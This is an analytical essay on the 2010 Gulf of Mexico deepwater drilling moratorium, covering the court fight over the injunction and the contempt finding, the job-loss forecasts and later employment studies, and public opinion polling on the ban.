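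The environmental groups made a different argument, telling Feldman that the regulator had been incompetent and corrupt. Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* describes years of oil companies "skirting" safety rules. Feldman replied that he didn't see how this argument helped the government. It helped quite a lot, because the companies relied heavily on the fact that most of the 33 rigs had passed inspection after the blowout, and a clean inspection means little if the inspector is incompetent or corrupt. Feldman himself conceded that passing might be irrelevant if the rules were inadequate.

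The groups then tried to have Feldman removed from the case because he had owned shares in several oil and drilling companies. He refused, finding no legal basis for the request, according to JURIST's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate original drilling moratorium* (2010).

### Twenty days without a ban

The injunction took effect immediately. Interior told the operators of the 33 wells in writing that the suspension had no legal effect for the time being, and on 23 June it told its staff not to enforce the May Directive. It did not write to the rest of the industry, although it had announced the ban to every leaseholder.

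Within hours of the ruling, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order "in the coming days". The next day he told a senator that he planned a new moratorium on exploration beyond 500 feet. On 28 June, Interior officials met industry representatives in Washington, and somebody asked whether deepwater drilling could resume. An assistant secretary answered that Interior intended to issue a second moratorium. James Noe, an executive at the drilling company Hercules Offshore who attended the meeting, took this as a signal that restarting wasn't worth the expense.

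The U.S. Department of the Interior also asked for a stay, an order that would put the injunction on hold during an appeal. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2010), the department argued that even Louisiana didn't object to every pause. A state team set up to fight the ban's economic effects had asked for a limit of 30 days, long enough for federal inspectors to check the rigs. So the state and the department disagreed more about the ban's length than about whether to have one.

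Feldman refused the stay on 24 June. Interior then asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, which also refused, by two votes to one, on 8 July. The panel's only reason was that Salazar had not shown that anyone was likely to start drilling before the appeal was over. If a deepwater rig did start, or was about to, he could ask the court again for emergency relief.

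Interior lost because its ban was still stopping drilling while a court forbade the department to enforce it. Doremus noticed that the same fact undermined the companies' case. The service companies depended on leaseholders to drill, so if no leaseholder was going to drill, lifting the ban would not bring back their business. In her view, Hornbeck should not have got an injunction and perhaps had no right to sue. Her argument seems right for the three weeks in question but less convincing for the full six months, because leaseholders might have resumed drilling if they had believed the ban was really over.

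The 33 rigs that the ban had stopped almost certainly did no drilling during those 20 days. *The Stealth Moratorium*, by the Pelican Institute, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, reported while the injunction was in force that none of them had returned to work and that none was due to in the next few weeks. In August, the companies complained in Hornbeck Offshore Services' *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief* that Salazar's statements had "chilled all drilling". Appeals judge Jennifer Elrod, who sided with the companies in 2012, wrote that "no one resumed drilling". Interior also had good reason to report any restarted rig, since that would have let it renew its request for a stay.

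The operators had good reason to wait. They had gone to some trouble to secure their wells, and a second ban might within days waste the money they spent on restarting. The injunction also only stopped Interior from using the May Directive as its reason for refusing to consider new permits. It did not require Interior to approve any.

### A new order and a dead injunction

On 12 July, four days after losing in the appeals court, Salazar replaced the May Directive with the July Directive. He then asked both courts to drop the matter as moot because the order the companies had challenged no longer existed.

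The companies called this a trick that would let any agency that lost in court escape the judgment by reissuing the same decision under a new date. Feldman largely agreed. In his ruling of 1 September he relied on an exception for defendants who voluntarily stop doing something and may well do it again, as Salazar already had by imposing a second moratorium. The Supreme Court had applied the exception in 1993 to the city of Jacksonville, which had repealed a disputed ordinance on contracts for minority-owned businesses and replaced it with a similar one.

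Feldman also doubted that the July order rested on much new evidence. Interior cited 618 documents, totaling more than 6,000 pages, that it had created since May. The companies calculated that these made up at most 22% of the record, and argued that Salazar could have made nearly every statement in the July order from material available in May. Feldman found the companies more persuasive. He thought Salazar should have asked the court to send the May decision back to Interior before replacing it, but he found no authority for treating the replacement as invalid because Salazar had not done so.

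On 29 September, the appeals court declined to decide whether Feldman had been right to grant the injunction against the May Directive. The majority held that the injunction was "legally and practically dead" because the directive was no longer in effect. Judge James Dennis, who had voted for Interior in July, disagreed. He wanted the court to rule on whether the first ban had been arbitrary, since the judges had a record of almost 4,000 pages and he thought the public was entitled to an answer.

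The next day Feldman rejected the companies' request to enforce the injunction against the new ban. Ensco and other offshore companies had challenged the July Directive in a separate suit on 20 July, and Texas had filed its own in August. But Salazar lifted the ban on 12 October, before Feldman could rule on the directive, Courthouse News reported. Feldman later ruled against Interior in a dispute over slow permits.

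### The contempt dispute

The only issue left in the original case was the legal bills. In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers, but a court can make a party that has disobeyed an order pay the other side's fees. The companies argued that Interior had disobeyed the injunction, and Feldman agreed on 2 February 2011. In the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), he found Interior in civil contempt for its "determined disregard" of the injunction. He wrote that each step it had taken since the injunction "showcases its defiance", as quoted in JURIST's *Federal judge finds US government in contempt for drilling moratorium* (2011). He later approved about $530,000 in fees and costs.

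Feldman objected that Interior hadn't asked his permission to reconsider the ban, had kept announcing that it would bring the ban back, and had told the industry to expect a new one. He did not treat issuing the July Directive as contempt in itself, because he accepted that doing so would read his injunction too broadly. The finding was odd because Interior had been allowed to issue a second ban but was apparently in contempt partly for saying that it would.

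Doremus thought the finding was absurd. She wrote in Legal Planet's *Contempt?* (2011) that Feldman had never ruled that Interior lacked the power to stop drilling, and that he seemed to expect officials "to read his mind rather than his written opinion".

The appeals court reversed the finding in November 2012, again by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Southwick had no doubt that Interior had wanted to restore the same ban from the moment it lost. But a party is in contempt only if clear and convincing evidence shows that it broke a clear and specific order. The injunction prohibited Interior only from enforcing the suspension dated 28 May 2010 and the notice that carried it out. It did not require Interior to let drilling resume or to return to court before issuing another order.

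Feldman's reasons for granting the injunction support the same conclusion. He blocked the first ban because Interior had not explained it properly, and an agency that loses on this ground can generally make the same decision again if it gives adequate reasons. If Feldman had found that the law did not allow such a ban at all, Southwick wrote, this would have been "a very different case". Feldman's formal order refers to violations of the Lands Act, while his opinion relies on the Administrative Procedure Act. But he examined only Interior's reasoning, and the appeals court read his ruling that way.

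Southwick called Interior's conduct an "end-run" around the injunction and suggested that a more broadly worded order could have prevented it.

Elrod thought the majority was being far too literal. She wanted to consider Interior's actions as a whole. Salazar had told the Senate twice that the moratorium was "in place" when a court had blocked it. He had promised an identical replacement before looking at any new evidence. Interior had notified the holders of some 4,500 leases about the ban, but only the 33 operators about the injunction. As a result, she argued, the first ban had remained "de facto in place", which Feldman had tried to prevent.

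Elrod compared the case with an earlier one in which American Airlines pilots were calling in sick in protest. A judge ordered their union to stop the protest, but union officials passed on the message so feebly that nobody took it seriously. The Fifth Circuit upheld a finding of contempt against them. Elrod saw the same "wink-and-a-nod" approach at Interior. She also worried about what would happen to the courts if the government could get around their orders so easily, especially in an emergency.

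Her account of the practical effect is hard to dispute, but the comparison with the pilots isn't quite right. The judge in that case had ordered the union to bring about the end of the protest, whereas Feldman had ordered Interior to stop enforcing a document, and there is no evidence that it enforced the document after that. Salazar's statements certainly discouraged drilling, but the companies would hardly have been better off if he had imposed the new ban without warning.

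The appeals court withdrew its opinion in April 2013 and issued a revised one with the same result. In the original, Southwick praised the speed and decisiveness of the executive branch and wrote that the national importance of the case weakened the finding of contempt. Elrod found this troubling. In the revised opinion, the court dropped the praise and treated the importance of the case as favoring neither side. It also accepted that a judge can punish conduct that breaks the "reasonably understood" meaning of an order, even if the order doesn't expressly forbid it. Elrod acknowledged the improvement in a much shorter dissent, but still thought the ruling would encourage people to look for clever ways around court orders.

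Interior therefore owed the companies nothing. After almost three years, they had no drilling and no money to show for their victory.

### What the companies got for their trouble

The companies that sued did get a better order. The July Directive answered two of Feldman's complaints by discussing alternatives and no longer relying on a depth limit. Salazar would have received more evidence anyway, but it is hard to believe he would have explained his reasons at such length that summer without the lawsuit. The suit made the ban easier to defend, which was not what the companies wanted.

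They also won a good deal of publicity. Opponents of the ban could now quote a federal judge who had called it punitive and found that the government had misdescribed its own experts' views. The newspapers took their usual sides. Drew records that the *Wall Street Journal* mocked Salazar's second attempt as "the new-old drilling ban", while the *New York Times* thought it necessary.

The suit left Interior without an enforceable ban for 20 days but did not change the planned end date of 30 November.

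Drew suggested that the companies' early court win may also have persuaded oil companies not to pull out of the Gulf. Only two of the 33 rigs had left by late August. Her explanation is possible, but she offered no direct evidence for it, and oil companies had other reasons to wait. They knew the ban was temporary, and moving a rig to another continent is expensive.

The companies also argued in their complaint that the Lands Act does not allow Interior to stop all deepwater drilling for six months, however good its reasons. No court decided this. Feldman did not need to once he had found Interior's explanation inadequate, and Salazar ended the ban before any judge had to. Doremus thought the Act clearly gave Interior the power, and the wording of the Act and its regulations seems to support her, but an oil company facing a similar ban today could still make the argument.

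## Forecasts and measurements of the economic cost

In the summer of 2010, forecasts of job losses from the moratorium ranged from about 8,000 to a million. Opponents of the moratorium relied heavily on these forecasts, but employment in the parts of Louisiana that depend most on offshore drilling then stayed level or rose slightly. The forecasts seem to have been too high because most forecasters assumed that companies would lay off nearly everyone on an idle rig, which they didn't do. BP was also spending billions of dollars on cleanup in the same region, which seems to have hidden some of the losses.

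### How the forecasts worked

Most forecasters used a multiplier, a number that converts a direct loss into a total one. When a rig is idle, its operator stops ordering pipe and fuel, so suppliers lose work, and people who lose their jobs spend less in local shops and restaurants. Economists estimate these effects from tables of what each industry buys from the others. The US Commerce Department publishes such multipliers, and local governments use them to predict the effects of a new stadium or a closed military base.

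Interior's internal estimate is a simple example. The Wall Street Journal's *Administration Risked 23,000 Jobs With Oil Drilling Ban, Documents Show*, from August 2010, revealed that senior officials had expected the ban to cost roughly 23,000 jobs. They went ahead because they did not trust the industry's safety equipment or the government's own inspections. Senator Landrieu gave a breakdown at a hearing that September, in a transcript that the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship (2014) later published: 9,000 direct jobs and 13,797 indirect ones. The economist Joseph Aldy gives the exact total as 23,247 in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2014). Landrieu had presumably rounded the direct figure down from 9,450, which makes the multiplier 2.46:

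9,450 direct jobs × 2.46 = 23,247 jobs in total

That is close to the entire workforce of the Gulf's deepwater rigs. Now suppose that employers keep four out of five of those workers on the payroll while the rigs are idle. The direct loss falls to 1,890 jobs:

1,890 direct jobs × 2.46 = about 4,650 jobs in total

Employers kept about four in five rig workers, but the second estimate is still too low because an idle rig with a full crew buys far fewer supplies than a working one.

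### Who forecast what

The Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association, a trade group, published one of the first estimates, and one of the highest. Economists at Louisiana State University published lower estimates in June. In July, Joseph Mason, a finance professor at the same university, published the lowest of all in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration* (2010). The government published its estimate on 16 September in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), usually called the interagency report.

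| Date in 2010 | Forecaster | Jobs lost | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | Over 30,000 | Louisiana |
| June | Dismukes, Louisiana State University | 9,462 | Louisiana |
| June | Richardson, Louisiana State University | 17,464 | Louisiana |
| July | Interior, internal estimate | 23,247 | Gulf Coast |
| July | Mason, for the American Energy Alliance | 8,169 | Gulf states |
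| 16 September | Interagency report | 8,000 to 12,000 | Gulf states |
| 21 September | Mason | 19,536 | Gulf states |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different areas and periods, and the area is not always clear. Aldy treats the oil association's figure as a forecast for Louisiana, while the interagency report lists it as 30,000 to 46,000 for the whole Gulf Coast.

Some forecasts were much higher. John Hofmeister, a former head of Shell, said 50,000 people could lose their jobs. The head of a Florida investment firm wrote that a longer ban could eliminate 200,000 jobs in drilling and services, and nearly a million after he applied a multiplier of 4.7. Only about 110,000 people in the Gulf states worked in oil and gas extraction and its support services, onshore and offshore, so the ban could not have eliminated 200,000 such jobs there even if it had shut down the entire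 industry.

### Why Mason's figure more than doubled

The American Energy Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, sponsored Mason's July study through a project called Save U.S. Energy Jobs, according to PR Newswire's *LSU Professor Warns Senate Committee of Detrimental Energy, Tax Policies*. The group also hosted his 2009 paper on the benefits of more offshore drilling, which he cites in *Testimony of Dr. Joseph R. Mason* (2011). His university chair is named for the Louisiana Bankers Association. Despite the group's sponsorship, Mason's first estimate was smaller than the Interior Department's.

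Mason based his estimate on lost oil production. The Louisiana oil association, relying on the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, had said that the ban would keep the equivalent of 80,000 barrels a day off the market. Over six months, that is 14.6 million barrels, worth about $1.1 billion at that summer's price of roughly $75 a barrel. He then applied the Commerce Department's multipliers for oil and gas extraction. Under these, a loss of $1 million in production eliminates 6.8 full-time jobs for a year in Louisiana and 8.3 in Texas, so a loss of $1.1 billion eliminates around 8,000.

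Mason's estimate was an odd measure of a drilling ban because it counted lost oil sales, which would mostly come later, and left out the main immediate loss, the money that companies had stopped spending on drilling. Existing wells kept producing throughout the ban, and a new well can take months or years to start. The government's energy statisticians expected the ban to reduce output by only about 10,000 barrels a day in September 2010 and by an average of around 80,000 barrels a day in 2011.

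Mason's September figure, which starts from that spending, was 19,536 jobs, according to *New Study*, a post by Jane Van Ryan (2010) for the American Petroleum Institute, another trade group. The government had estimated a $1.8 billion fall in drilling spending and assumed that one job is lost for every $92,136 of lost spending. Dividing the first number by the second gives 19,536. Mason had evidently used the government's calculation but left out the last step, in which the government cut the result by about half. The increase from 8,169 therefore does not mean that he had found more layoffs over the summer.

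Van Ryan described the new figure as 40 to 60% higher than the government's, but it was 63% higher than the top of the government's range and more than double the bottom.

By December Mason was treating this forecast as something that had happened. PR Newswire's *Obama Drilling Reversal Jeopardizes Trillions in Economic Opportunity* (2010) quotes him as saying that the administration had "cost nearly 20,000 Gulf workers their jobs as of September". The following March he put the regional loss at 13,000, which he described as an increase from his original 8,000, in a release included in Blogsmith Consulting's *19,000 Jobs Worth $1.1 Billion in Wages Lost Nationally Since Offshore Drilling* (2011). Neither figure came from a count of people who had lost their jobs. Extending his July estimates from six months to nine and a half, the time from the start of the ban to mid-March, gives almost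 exactly the March figures for jobs, wages and taxes. He seems to have extended the old calculation as though the ban had never ended, presumably because the government was still issuing few permits.

### How the government reached 8,000 to 12,000

The interagency report was the first forecast to draw on what companies had actually done. Agency staff spoke to drilling contractors, oil companies and service firms that together had direct knowledge of more than half the Gulf's floating rigs. Nearly all of these companies had kept most of their workers, because skilled crews are expensive to replace and the ban was due to end in November. Many crews were repairing and upgrading equipment, and some had gone to work elsewhere.

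The staff then worked through the following steps:

1. Of the 46 deepwater rigs working in April, an average of 31 would be idle or gone during the six months.
2. Renting a rig makes up about half the cost of running it, and companies with long leases had to go on paying. They cut nearly all of the other half, so spending on an idle rig fell by 47.5%. Spending on a rig that left the Gulf fell to zero.
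3. Total spending therefore fell by $1.95 billion, from a normal $4.82 billion.
4. Idle workers would still receive about $141 million from their employers or from BP's fund for rig workers, which reduced the loss to about $1.8 billion.
5. At $92,136 per job, that is about 19,500 jobs.
6. The staff took between 40 and 60% of this number, to get 8,000 to 12,000.

About 2,000 of the lost jobs would be on the rigs. This number includes everyone on the rigs that left, although many of those workers probably kept their jobs and moved with them.

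Mason published a critique five days later, objecting to the undisclosed survey methods, the $141 million deduction and the "ad hoc" final cut. He was right that nobody outside the government could check the interviews, which the staff had promised to keep confidential. But later evidence supports what the companies told the staff about keeping their workers.

His second objection is weak. Workers who are still being paid still spend money locally, so it makes sense to deduct their wages. The deduction removes only about 1,500 jobs before the final cut, and Mason keeps it in his own figure of 19,536.

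The final cut is much harder to defend. The staff wrote that they did not know "with precision" how far the usual multiplier overstated the loss, and they gave no calculation for the 40 and 60%. Michael Giberson, writing on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, pointed out that without this cut the government's figure would have been close to Interior's earlier 23,000. He thought the good news came mainly from an assumption. He also wondered whether the administration had made the same adjustment for "cash for clunkers", its temporary subsidy for trading in old cars. The question was fair because the $92,136 figure came from the government's estimate of jobs created by the 2009 stimulus, which was also temporary. In *Gulf Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, David Kreutzer (2010) argued that applying the logic consistently would have given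 an estimate of 20,000 to 40,000 lost jobs.

The staff had two reasons for the cut. They expected suppliers, like rig owners, to keep workers during a short stoppage, which is plausible, at least for companies with enough cash. They also expected BP's cleanup spending to make up for some of the lost business. That spending is a reason to expect less unemployment in the region, but it does not reduce the cost of the ban itself, because BP would have had to clean up the oil anyway. An estimate of the ban's effect alone should probably have used a smaller cut.

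But there is also reason to think all these forecasts were too high, because they compare the ban with a summer of normal drilling. Even without a ban, companies and regulators would surely have slowed down to check equipment after a disaster on this scale. Using this method, I would estimate a number above 12,000 before allowing for that slowdown and a lower number after, but there is no good way to say how much lower.

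The totals are also in job-years. A job-year is one full-time job for a year, so 10,000 job-years could be 20,000 people out of work for six months. This makes the forecast difficult to compare with a monthly count of people at work.

Salazar had none of these estimates when he first imposed the ban. Rebecca Blank, the Commerce Department official who presented the government's findings to the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, said that to her knowledge nobody had done an economic analysis beforehand, though she had not been directly involved.

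### Early signs in the employment data

By late August the worst forecasts looked doubtful. John Broder and Clifford Krauss of the New York Times reported in *Job Losses Over Drilling Ban Fail to Materialize* (2010) that oil-related unemployment claims along the Gulf Coast were in the hundreds rather than the thousands. Companies were waiting to see how long the ban would last before making large cuts.

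Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas asked people claiming unemployment benefits whether they were claiming because of the moratorium. By 13 September, 820 of the more than 300,000 current claimants in the three states had said yes, 734 of them in Louisiana. Self-employed people cannot normally claim these benefits, so the count would have missed the owners of small supply businesses.

The interagency report also looked at the five oil parishes: Iberia, Lafayette, Lafourche, St. Mary and Terrebonne. Employment there rose by 0.7% between April and July, the same as in Louisiana as a whole. Their unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the state and 0.2 for the country. The figures are not seasonally adjusted and end less than halfway through the ban. Still, a loss of 10,000 or more jobs would have been hard to miss in an area with about 260,000 workers.

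### Aldy's comparison of coastal and inland counties

Four years later, Aldy, an economist at Harvard's Kennedy School, tried to measure more carefully what had happened. The school's Taubman Center supported the research. In 2010 he had been one of the White House officials who edited the summary of the 30-Day Report, so he was studying the effects of a policy he had helped present to the public. His paper does not mention this, though it uses public employment data that other economists can check.

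Aldy's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places affected by an event with the change over the same period in unaffected places. If employment rises by 2% in the oil parishes and by 1% in similar places elsewhere, the estimated effect is a gain of one percentage point. The method works only if employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the event. Employment moved almost identically in both groups from January to April 2010, which supports this assumption, although four months is a short time.

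The data came from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which counts jobs from employers' unemployment insurance records. It leaves out the self-employed. Aldy used 534 counties and parishes in the five Gulf states, of which 139 were coastal and 395 inland. The inland ones served as the comparison group. He treated the five oil parishes as exposed to the ban from June to October, and the other coastal counties as exposed to the spill from May to July. His main equation, slightly simplified, was:

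log(employment) = county effect + month effect + β × (other coastal county during the spill) + γ × (oil parish during the ban) + error

The county effect accounts for differences in size between places, and the month effect for changes that hit the whole region. The coefficient γ then measures the change in the oil parishes during the ban that these two effects don't explain.

Aldy estimated that employment there was 1.2% higher than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0%), or about 3,000 extra jobs, and that average wages were about 2% higher. But in Florida south of the Panhandle, where tourists stayed away, employment fell by 2.7%, or about 50,000 jobs.

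The employment gain in the oil parishes is not very robust. It disappeared when Aldy extended the data back to 2008 to allow for seasonal patterns, with estimates ranging from a loss of 0.5% to a gain of 0.3%. It also disappeared when he compared the parishes with counties in the rest of the United States instead of inland Gulf counties. None of these smaller estimates is statistically different from zero. The wage increase persisted in nearly every version of the analysis.

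Aldy calls the results from the longer period "fairly precise zeroes", but their margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. The parishes had roughly 280,000 jobs, so his estimates are consistent with a net loss of 4,000 or 5,000 jobs, but not 15,000.

Aldy also looked for job losses in mining support, the industry that includes well drilling and that the ban should have hit hardest. In the 2010 data, employment in this industry fell by 6.3% in the oil parishes. In the longer data, it did not fall in those parishes, but it rose by 14% in Louisiana's other coastal parishes and fell by 11% on the Alabama coast. Privacy rules hide the figures for many counties, so Aldy had only 118 counties for this test. Drilling support may well have lost jobs, but these results are too inconsistent to show how many.

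Other measures were more favorable. The number of businesses in the oil parishes rose by about 1 to 4% in most versions of the analysis, and sales tax revenue there rose by 11% relative to inland parishes. However, the tax figure covers July 2010 to June 2011, and the ban was in force for less than a third of that period.

### The ban and the cleanup at the same time

The oil parishes went through the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium in the same few months. No group of parishes had the moratorium without the cleanup, so Aldy could measure only the combined effect of all three.

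Spending on the cleanup was much larger than the drop in spending by drilling companies. BP said it had spent over $8 billion on the response during the first three months of the ban, while the government estimated that drilling companies had cut their spending by about $1 billion in that period. Not all of BP's money stayed in the Gulf, but the response employed nearly 50,000 people at its height and used about 8,000 vessels. BP paid boat owners between $1,200 and $3,000 a day. Aldy compares the effect to that of a government stimulus in a short summary published by Resources for the Future, a research institute that also issued his paper.

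Aldy compared the oil parishes with Louisiana's other coastal parishes, which also had the spill and the cleanup but much less drilling work. The moratorium appeared to have created jobs in some versions of the comparison and destroyed them in others. He judged the comparison inconclusive and thought the cleanup had probably been more intense in the oil parishes.

Florida provides a very rough estimate of the cleanup's effect on employment. The Panhandle had both the spill and the cleanup, while the coast further south had the spill but almost no cleanup. Aldy suggests, based on this difference, that the cleanup may have raised employment by 1 to 2%. If it had the same effect in Louisiana's oil parishes, where total employment rose by 0 to 1.2%, the ban and the spill together could have reduced employment there by anywhere from zero to about 5,600 jobs. Florida's beach towns are not much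 like Louisiana's oil ports, so this is only a guide to the likely scale.

Aldy's study therefore does not fully refute the forecasts. Most forecasters were predicting the effect of the ban with everything else unchanged, while he measured what happened when much else changed too. All the job losses forecast in 2010 fell outside his margins of error, so they poorly predicted what Louisiana would experience. The highest forecasts were also wrong about the effect of the ban alone, because they assumed mass layoffs on the rigs that never came. But his results are compatible with the ban alone having eliminated several thousand jobs, a loss hidden by cleanup work.

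### Lost and delayed oil

The ban also delayed oil production. Government statisticians assumed that companies would have drilled 34 production wells during the six months, each starting at about 5,300 barrels a day. On that basis, the interagency report estimated the lost output at 31,000 barrels a day in the last quarter of 2010 and 82,000 in 2011. For 2011, the drilling regulator estimated 83,600 barrels a day and Wood Mackenzie estimated 93,000.

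The loss for 2011 was about 1.5% of US crude production and 0.09% of world demand for oil and other liquid fuels, too little to affect prices noticeably. Companies could still produce the oil later. Whether they and the government would lose money from the delay depended on the future price of oil.

The forecast assumed that companies would get permits and resume drilling at their old pace as soon as the ban ended. They did not, so the total loss from the ban and the slow permitting that followed was probably larger than forecast.

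### Who bore the losses

Large companies coped fairly well. Rig owners kept collecting rent on long leases, and most rig workers kept their jobs. The oil companies had to pay for rigs they could not use, but they could afford to wait.

Small suppliers were in a worse position. The government estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 of the lost jobs would be onshore, mostly at businesses that supplied the rigs or served rig workers. Charlie Goodson, who owned a restaurant in Lafayette with 44 employees, told senators that he had frozen hiring and pay, and that he would stop serving lunch and cut 11 jobs if business did not improve. Job counts do not capture a pay freeze or a bad year for the owner. Blank admitted that her staff had not spoken to small businesses for their report.

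BP's $100 million fund did little for these people at first. BP had agreed to it in talks with the White House on 16 June, and the Baton Rouge Area Foundation, a local charity, ran it. The first round, in September 2010, offered grants of $3,000 to $30,000 to people who had been working on deepwater rigs on 6 May and had since lost their jobs. It paid $5.6 million to 347 people. A second round in spring 2011 covered support workers such as caterers and shipyard staff, and paid $5.8 million to 408 people. Together, the two rounds used about 11% of the fund.

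Aldy interprets the low take-up of the fund's grants as a sign that the ban had little economic impact. This is good evidence about rig workers, since few people who had lost a job would ignore a grant of up to $30,000. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the fund paid only people who had lost their jobs. A boat owner without customers or a welder whose hours had been cut could not get a grant.

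Some of those businesses sued BP to recover their losses. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a company that spills oil must pay for the resulting economic losses, and the businesses argued that there would have been no ban without BP's blowout. In March 2016 Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans who oversaw the spill litigation, rejected this argument in a group of test cases. He held that the losses resulted from the government's concern about other wells, not from the oil that spilled from BP's. BP's 2012 settlement with Gulf businesses and residents had also excluded losses caused by the ban, which left most suppliers to bear those losses themselves.

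## What opinion surveys found

Most Americans had much less at stake in the moratorium than Louisiana's suppliers did, and a majority supported it in June and July 2010. By mid-August the country was evenly divided. Pollsters asked about the ban only occasionally but asked about offshore drilling in general all summer. Some commentators wrongly treated these general answers as a verdict on the ban, because plenty of people wanted offshore drilling to continue and also wanted a pause after the blowout.

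### Polls on the ban

The four national polls below asked about suspending drilling. Gallup's *Americans Divided About Future Gulf Drilling* (2010) describes the last one, and the environmental news site Planetsave reported that poll's exact percentages.

| Date in 2010 | Pollster and sample | Question | For a ban | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | CNN/Opinion Research, 534 adults | Approve or disapprove of suspending all new offshore drilling for six months | 58% | 41% |
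| 17–24 June | Marist, 813 registered voters | Support or oppose a temporary halt to new drilling in "currently protected areas" offshore | 46% | 45% |
| 7–11 July | ABC News/Washington Post, 1,288 adults | Support or oppose the current six-month ban while authorities investigate the spill | 56% | 39% |
| 14–15 August | Gallup, half of a sample of 1,074 adults | Keep the ban, or lift it and let drilling resume before November | 46% | 47% |

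The Marist result is the least useful because the question's phrase "currently protected areas" suggests places where companies already weren't allowed to drill. It is hard to know what people thought they were supporting. The CNN and ABC questions were clearer, but both described a ban on all new offshore drilling. The actual moratorium covered only deep water, so support for it was probably at least as high.

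Support for the moratorium fell ten points between the ABC and Gallup polls, which is more than sampling error is likely to explain. BP had capped the well in the meantime, so some of the fall was probably real. But the ABC interviewers reminded people that the ban was meant to give investigators time, while Gallup offered resuming drilling as an alternative. This difference in wording could easily account for several points.

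Gallup found respondents evenly split on lifting the ban, but with large differences between groups. Two thirds of Republicans wanted to lift it, and 64% of Democrats wanted to keep it. More men than women favored lifting it, 54% to 41%.

There is no good evidence that a national majority had turned against the ban before Salazar lifted it. The Gallup poll had a margin of error of five percentage points and took place eight weeks before the ban ended, so a small majority may have opposed the ban by October.

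### The 73% who supposedly opposed it

In mid-July, Bloomberg News reported that most Americans opposed Obama's deepwater ban and that 73% thought it unnecessary. Van Ryan (2010) of the American Petroleum Institute relayed the finding in *Poll*, writing that it "cuts across the political spectrum", with 65% of Democrats against the ban.

*Bloomberg News misrepresents its own Obama/BP polling results* (Boehlert, 2010), a critique from the media watchdog Media Matters, reproduces Bloomberg's poll question in full and points out that it was not about the moratorium. People had to say either that the spill proved offshore drilling too dangerous and the country should ban it, or that the spill was a freak accident, drilling could be safe, and the country should not ban it. Someone who wanted companies to stop for six months and then resume would naturally have picked the second statement, and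 Bloomberg would have counted that person as an opponent of the moratorium.

Mother Jones' *Bloomberg's Bad Oil Drilling Poll* (2010) called Bloomberg's story "stunningly bad journalism", a harsh judgment but hard to dispute. Bloomberg's interviews ran from 9 to 12 July, overlapping with the ABC poll in which 56% supported the six-month ban.

### Wanting both a pause and more oil

In the ABC poll, 56% supported the ban. The interviewers then asked how much offshore drilling there should be once it ended, and 44% wanted about the same amount as before, 21% wanted more, and 31% wanted less. Since 65% wanted at least as much drilling as before, at least a fifth of the sample must have supported the ban and also wanted this.

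In a Pew Research Center poll of 1,010 adults on 10–13 June, 31% chose to expand offshore drilling, 35% chose to continue existing drilling but ban new drilling, and 22% chose to ban all of it. Pew combined the first two groups and reported that two thirds of Americans favored offshore drilling. It would be equally accurate to combine the last two and report that 57% wanted to ban new drilling with no end date.

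Answers to some question wordings showed little effect from the spill. Ipsos asked whether offshore drilling was necessary so that America could produce its own energy, or a bad idea because of the environmental risks. In early May 60% called it necessary, compared with 62% in mid-June. Other pollsters found that support for more drilling fell over the same weeks.

### How far support for drilling fell, and when it came back

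From 2008 onwards, Pew repeatedly asked, in the same words, whether people favored "allowing more offshore oil and gas drilling in U.S. waters," which makes this question the best way to follow opinion. Pew Research Center's *November 3-6, 2011, Omnibus Final Topline* (2011) lists the results.

| Date | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 68% | 27% |
| February 2010 | 63% | 31% |
| 6–9 May 2010 | 54% | 38% |
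| 16–20 June 2010 | 44% | 52% |
| 13–18 October 2010 | 51% | 41% |
| March 2011 | 57% | 37% |
| November 2011 | 58% | 35% |

Support for offshore drilling fell by 19 points between February and June 2010. At first the drop came entirely from Democrats and independents, according to Pew Research Center's *Post Spill, Still Drill?* (2010). Republican support fell later, from 74% to 63% by June, according to Pew's *Obama's Ratings Little Affected by Recent Turmoil*. In June, 69% of Democrats were opposed.

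Fox News and Gallup asked very similar questions about "increasing" drilling in coastal areas. In Fox's polls of registered voters, support fell from 70% two weeks before the blowout to 60% in early May and 44% in early June. Gallup's late-May figure of 52% among registered voters is between the last two. Even then, only 19% of adults opposed all drilling in coastal waters, according to Gallup's *Americans Divided on Increased Coastal Oil Drilling* (2010).

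Support for more drilling was lowest in June, when oil was still flowing. By mid-August, opposition to more coastal drilling had fallen to 36% in an AP-GfK poll, from 41% in June. In Pew's October survey, which began the day after Salazar lifted the ban, a slim majority again favored more drilling, but support was still 12 points lower than in February. Pew Research Center (2012) did not find support back at its earlier level until March 2012, when it reached 65% while gas prices were rising.

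The recovery began while the ban was in force and continued for more than a year after it ended. People seem to have been reacting mainly to the oil in the water, and later to the price of fuel. The polls show no obvious effect from the ban, though they were far enough apart that they could have missed a small one.

### Louisiana and its neighbors

The spill did not turn most Louisiana voters against offshore drilling. Public Policy Polling surveyed 492 of them on 12–13 June, while oil was washing ashore, and Jensen's *Louisianans Support Off-Shore Drilling* reported that 77% supported drilling off the state's coast and 12% opposed it. The spill had made 31% less supportive of offshore drilling and 28% more supportive, and had made no difference to the rest.

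When the firm asked Louisianans which aspect of drilling concerned them more, 45% chose the economic impact and 41% the environmental impact. The difference was within the margin of error, although the firm's president thought Louisianans "more concerned about the closure of oil rigs than of beaches".

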